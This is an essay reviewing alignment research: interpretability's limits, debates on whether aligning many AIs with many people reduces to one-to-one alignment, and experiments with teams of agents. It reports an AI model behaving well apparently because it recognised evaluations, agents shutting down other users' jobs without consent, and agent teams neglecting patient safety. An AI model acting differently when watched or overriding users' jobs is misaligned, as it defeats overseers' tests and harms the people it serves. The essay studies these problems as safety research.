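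By the start of December 2025, Nanda's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing measurable tasks related to safety and trying the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. Anthropic had used the same technique to find its 30 million features. The autoencoders' reconstructions improved but still had significant error, and the team didn't know how small the error had to be for any particular use. In Shimi's terms, researchers had a partial solution whose value they couldn't judge.

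The blog Astral Codex Ten describes similar disappointments across the field. Teams mapping the same AI got different results, and features that had seemed specific turned out to be vague. A feature researchers thought meant "God" might respond to any religious or awe-inspiring text.

DeepMind's best example of useful partial understanding came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests and behaved well in them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. They could show that the 0% was misleading while understanding very little of the model, but they couldn't establish the true rate because the correction was only partial.

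Defenders of the ambitious programme reply that such results are a poor guide to what basic science can achieve. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that people can almost never say beforehand how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum added that if researchers judge every project by whether it improves a safety score, they will stop asking whether they have learned anything about the model. The critic's example was a newer method in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. Its developers acknowledge that the descriptions may include things that aren't there.

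Google DeepMind concedes part of this, calling full reverse-engineering one bet among several and accepting that it might work with more time. Nanda limited his forecast to human research, saying he couldn't predict what large numbers of AI systems doing research might discover. The disappointments of 2024 and 2025 are therefore weak evidence about what interpretability will eventually achieve. They are better evidence on Shimi's question, whether anyone should have relied on it being ready in time.

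In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, defends long-term work in the field. He argues that because people built neural networks, they should find them easier to understand than living things, which biologists are not deterred from studying. But he had no safety success to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, they fixed it without analysing the model's internal mechanisms. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expected those tests to start failing as the stakes rose.

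## The claim that aligning many AIs with many people reduces to aligning one with one

Shimi's second example comes from conceptual research. *Single-single alignment* means aligning one AI with one person, and *multi-multi alignment* means getting good outcomes from many AIs that serve many people. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) divided safety research in the same way, but they wrote about "delegation", in which people hand over tasks and responsibilities to AI systems. Their scheme also covers one person with many AIs and many people sharing one AI.

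They argued that the one-to-one case would not last long. Once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful AI, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also sell copies for profit, and rival groups will try to build their own. So the many-party problem would probably arrive soon after the first good methods for the one-to-one case.

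Critch and Krueger didn't predict whether people would cope. They cited as a reason for optimism the Montreal Protocol, which banned ozone-destroying chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Their reasons for pessimism included the 2010 "flash crash", when competing firms' trading algorithms set off a sudden fall in the stock market. They thought it wise to work out multi-multi solutions in technical detail before the world needed them.

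### The reduction and its defenders

According to the reduction, people can leave most of the work on multi-multi alignment to AI. If researchers fully solve single-single alignment, anyone who cares about multi-multi alignment can ask their AI to work on it, and a capable enough AI will do it better than they would.

This is different from claiming that serving each person well produces a good result for everyone. For example, drivers who each take their fastest route can still jam a road. A defender of the reduction can accept this and reply that traffic engineers know how to deal with jams, and that an aligned AI would be a better engineer than any human.

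Shimi doesn't name the people who defend this claim, but several people made similar arguments in the comments on two LessWrong posts by Critch, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), Critch argued that alignment research is not enough to prevent human extinction because it concentrates on one AI and one user. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021) tells stories in which AI technology leads to extinction although no single person or machine is the cause.

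In one story, companies automate their management and trade mostly with each other. Boards of directors tell their automated chief executives to consult them less often, because consultation slows the company down. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. The companies eventually use up things people need to live, such as farmland and oxygen.

One commenter thought it plausible that cooperation reduces to "just" solving single-single alignment, but wanted more research on the question. The commenter argued that people could delegate the design of cooperative AI to an aligned AI, even one that wasn't designed to cooperate. Uncooperative AIs would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance of others doing the same.

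Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought that good single-single alignment would basically prevent the disasters in Critch's stories. An AI that really served a company's shareholders would have no reason to let them run out of oxygen while it secured supplies for new factories. It could explain the danger to the board and look for a way out. Christiano expected reasonably aligned AIs to have much the same coordination problems as people, and he valued work on existing human institutions above most technical research on groups of AIs. But he agreed that many important problems would remain, so he was arguing more that single-single alignment should take priority than that the other problems reduce to it completely.

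Another commenter relied on governments. A handful of powers control a large share of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI industry, so they are few enough to strike a bargain and strong enough to enforce it. Their AI advisers would warn leaders that they and everyone else were about to die. The commenter thought this would motivate them as nuclear war does, and much more than climate change does.

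### Whether obedient AI would be enough

Shimi again grants the reduction and asks how good the one-to-one solution has to be. He thinks it requires an AI that learns a person's CEV and pursues it, which is much more than an AI that "does what I ask without killing me". He found it far more plausible that researchers would build the obedient kind long before the kind that pursues CEV, so they might have only obedient AI when they faced the many-party problem. In a footnote, he adds that most people he had seen defending the reduction were themselves working mainly on the obedient kind, which he considered sensible because it is more tractable.

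Events since 2022 support him on timing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection that the AI coding tool Claude Code would write over 20% of public contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub by the end of 2026. Different people's agents already work on the same code, and nobody has built an AI that learns and pursues anyone's CEV.

Shimi is less convincing on the need for CEV. The commenter who relied on governments asked only for AI that is "trying to help you and not lie to you and murder you", with roughly human-level abilities, and thought this would remove most of the risk. That is very close to the AI Shimi considers insufficient. Such an AI could draft treaties, forecast the results of a conflict and search for deals that leave both sides better off. People who defend the reduction while working on obedient AI may believe that obedient AI can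 help build whatever is still missing.

But an obedient AI works on multi-multi alignment only if somebody asks it to, and it will just as readily help a company beat its rivals. In Critch's story, the boards ask for speed, and their AIs may warn them about the consequences before complying. Christiano replied that an AI which keeps its board happy while drifting further from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. He was therefore assuming an AI somewhere between Shimi's two kinds. It wouldn't have to know what people would want after long reflection, but it would have to protect what they obviously care about, such as staying alive, when their instructions conflict with that.

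The AI's advice also has to be good. Another participant imagined military AIs that are mostly loyal but bad at bargaining. They make hair-trigger threats, convince their leaders in good faith that this is the best strategy, and end up in a war that moves too fast for anyone to stop. The commenter who relied on governments doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems. The participant who had imagined the scenario answered that leaders might trust the AIs because they were excellent at other things.

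Critch made a version of Shimi's general point in the same discussion. He thought it unsafe to treat alignment as something an AI either has or lacks, because 1 to the millionth power is 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The calculation is right if a million decisions must all go well and nobody corrects mistakes, but it is too pessimistic if the AIs report their mistakes and people can fix them, as Christiano expected of an aligned AI. Shimi's objection therefore works well against the claim that one obedient AI per person is enough, but CEV is probably a higher standard than the reduction needs.

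Krueger, Jan Kulveit and colleagues later argued more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to take part in them. As AI replaces human work and thought, these institutions will need people less, and voting and consumer choice may lose much of their force. Losses of human influence in one area would worsen losses in the others, since economic power influences politics and culture. The paper offers no experiment. A defender of the reduction can reply, as Christiano did to Critch, that AIs that really served people would warn them and help them resist. That reply is weaker if the AIs are merely obedient, because the institutions will give them orders too.

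### Whether "human values" can be broken into parts

A commenter under Shimi's post suggested that the weakness might lie in "human values" themselves. A plan to find out what people value and then pursue it relies on values surviving reductionism, and it fails if explaining them through their parts leaves less than the planners had hoped for. The commenter called this the inverse of saying that something important changes between one person and many. It might also mean that researchers are deeply confused, and that "human values" refers to an incoherent cluster of things.

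A more capable AI may be better at judging what people want, and researchers can keep improving an incomplete alignment scheme, but neither helps if the scheme's goal isn't well defined.

A classic voting paradox, which the commenter doesn't mention, shows how this can happen in a group. Suppose a town can build one thing. Ann ranks a park first, a library second and a pool third. Ben's order is library, pool, park, and Cara's is pool, park, library. Two of the three prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the park. Even if each of them had an AI that knew their preferences perfectly, the AIs would have no majority favourite to pursue.

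The three residents need some further rule for choosing, and they may disagree about that too. Their AIs could help them settle on one, so the paradox doesn't refute the reduction. But the residents would still have to make a decision, because the AIs couldn't find the answer just by studying each of them more closely. The commenter allowed that CEV might already deal with the problem, but thought this was partly an empirical question.

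### The cost of agreement

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, gives a mathematical result on how much harder agreement becomes as groups grow. The paper considers *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* objectives, each of which gives every possible situation a score from 0 to 1. The agents have different private information and start with different beliefs about which situation they are in. They exchange messages and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They agree when, on every objective, any two agents' expected scores are very likely to differ by at most a small amount *ε*.

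Nayebi proves that in the worst cases, agents have to exchange a number of bits at least proportional to *M* × *N*² × log(1/*ε*), whatever method of communication they use. Doubling the number of objectives (*M*) doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents (*N*) quadruples it. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the agents still have to exchange this much information.

Suppose 500 people each need to agree only with their own AI. The minimum for each pair is proportional to 2², so the total is proportional to 2,000. If all 1,000 agents must agree with one another on the same objectives, the minimum is proportional to 1,000², or a million, which is 500 times as much. In this model, solving the one-to-one problem for every pair leaves most of the work undone.

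An aligned AI might still be able to do that work. Nayebi also proves that rational agents can reach agreement after a finite number of messages, and recommends keeping the list of objectives short. Computers can often handle work that grows with the square of the number of agents. Agents with limited computing power face a harder problem, since one family of methods can take exponentially longer as the number of possible situations grows.

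The model also leaves out much of what makes multi-multi alignment hard. Its agents all use the same scores for each objective and disagree because they have different information and beliefs, so they would agree at once if they knew exactly what situation they were in. Rival companies may understand each other perfectly and still want different things. The model is also too strict in requiring every two agents to agree on every objective, since real societies get by without this.

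### Experiments with groups of agents

Paliskara and colleagues tested what happens when users with different goals each have their own agent. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for adding code to a project, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups sharing a food order or booking. They compared a single agent serving everyone with a team of agents that served one user each and could message one another. They chose requests that current models can handle individually, so that poor results would reflect poor coordination.

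The shared agent did better in all four settings. The table gives results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second. The figures for the computing budget and the code queue are percentages of the best possible outcome. The figures for the clinic are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Setting | One shared agent | One agent per user | One agent per user, with a fix |
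|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | Better than the shared agent with 4 or 8 users |
| Code queue | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
| Clinic | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% | 95.3%, 91.8% |

In the computing setting, agents in large teams often did nothing. With four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% acted at some point, but with sixteen only 10% did. GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results, so a good outcome for the group sometimes left individual users worse off.

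The fixes were fairly simple. In the computing setting, the researchers added a lead agent and told it to put the most valuable work first. In the clinic, they told agents not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day appointment. In the food and booking setting, agents often placed the order before reading a message about what somebody wanted. When the software made them read their messages first, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 73% of the runs they had failed, compared with about 46% when the researchers reran them without this change. The researchers didn't give the shared agent similar help, so the table doesn't show that corrected teams are better than a corrected shared agent.

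These results are good evidence that serving each user well doesn't automatically serve the group. They are much weaker evidence against the reduction, because nobody asked an aligned AI to work out how the group should operate. The researchers used language models to help refine the instructions that fixed the teams, so AI that merely does as asked can evidently contribute something to multi-multi problems, at least when the people asking want the whole group to do well.

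Trouble can arise even without conflicting interests. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied agents that all had the same goals. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers gave the task either to a single agent or to a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

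A more capable model didn't reliably make a safer team. Teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gaps for the two least capable models were only about 1 and 5 points. But when the task was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The teams that missed more sepsis cases also spent less money, so they failed one instruction but came closer to meeting the other.

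Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for another agent to fix. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The same behaviours explained the gap in the news task less clearly. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a lead agent that could change any part of the program.

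That remedy was easy to apply because the whole team worked for the same employer. Paliskara and colleagues warn that workspaces shared by different people's agents may not have a team lead available. Rival companies or countries would first have to agree on who appoints the lead and what it may do, which is already a multi-multi problem.
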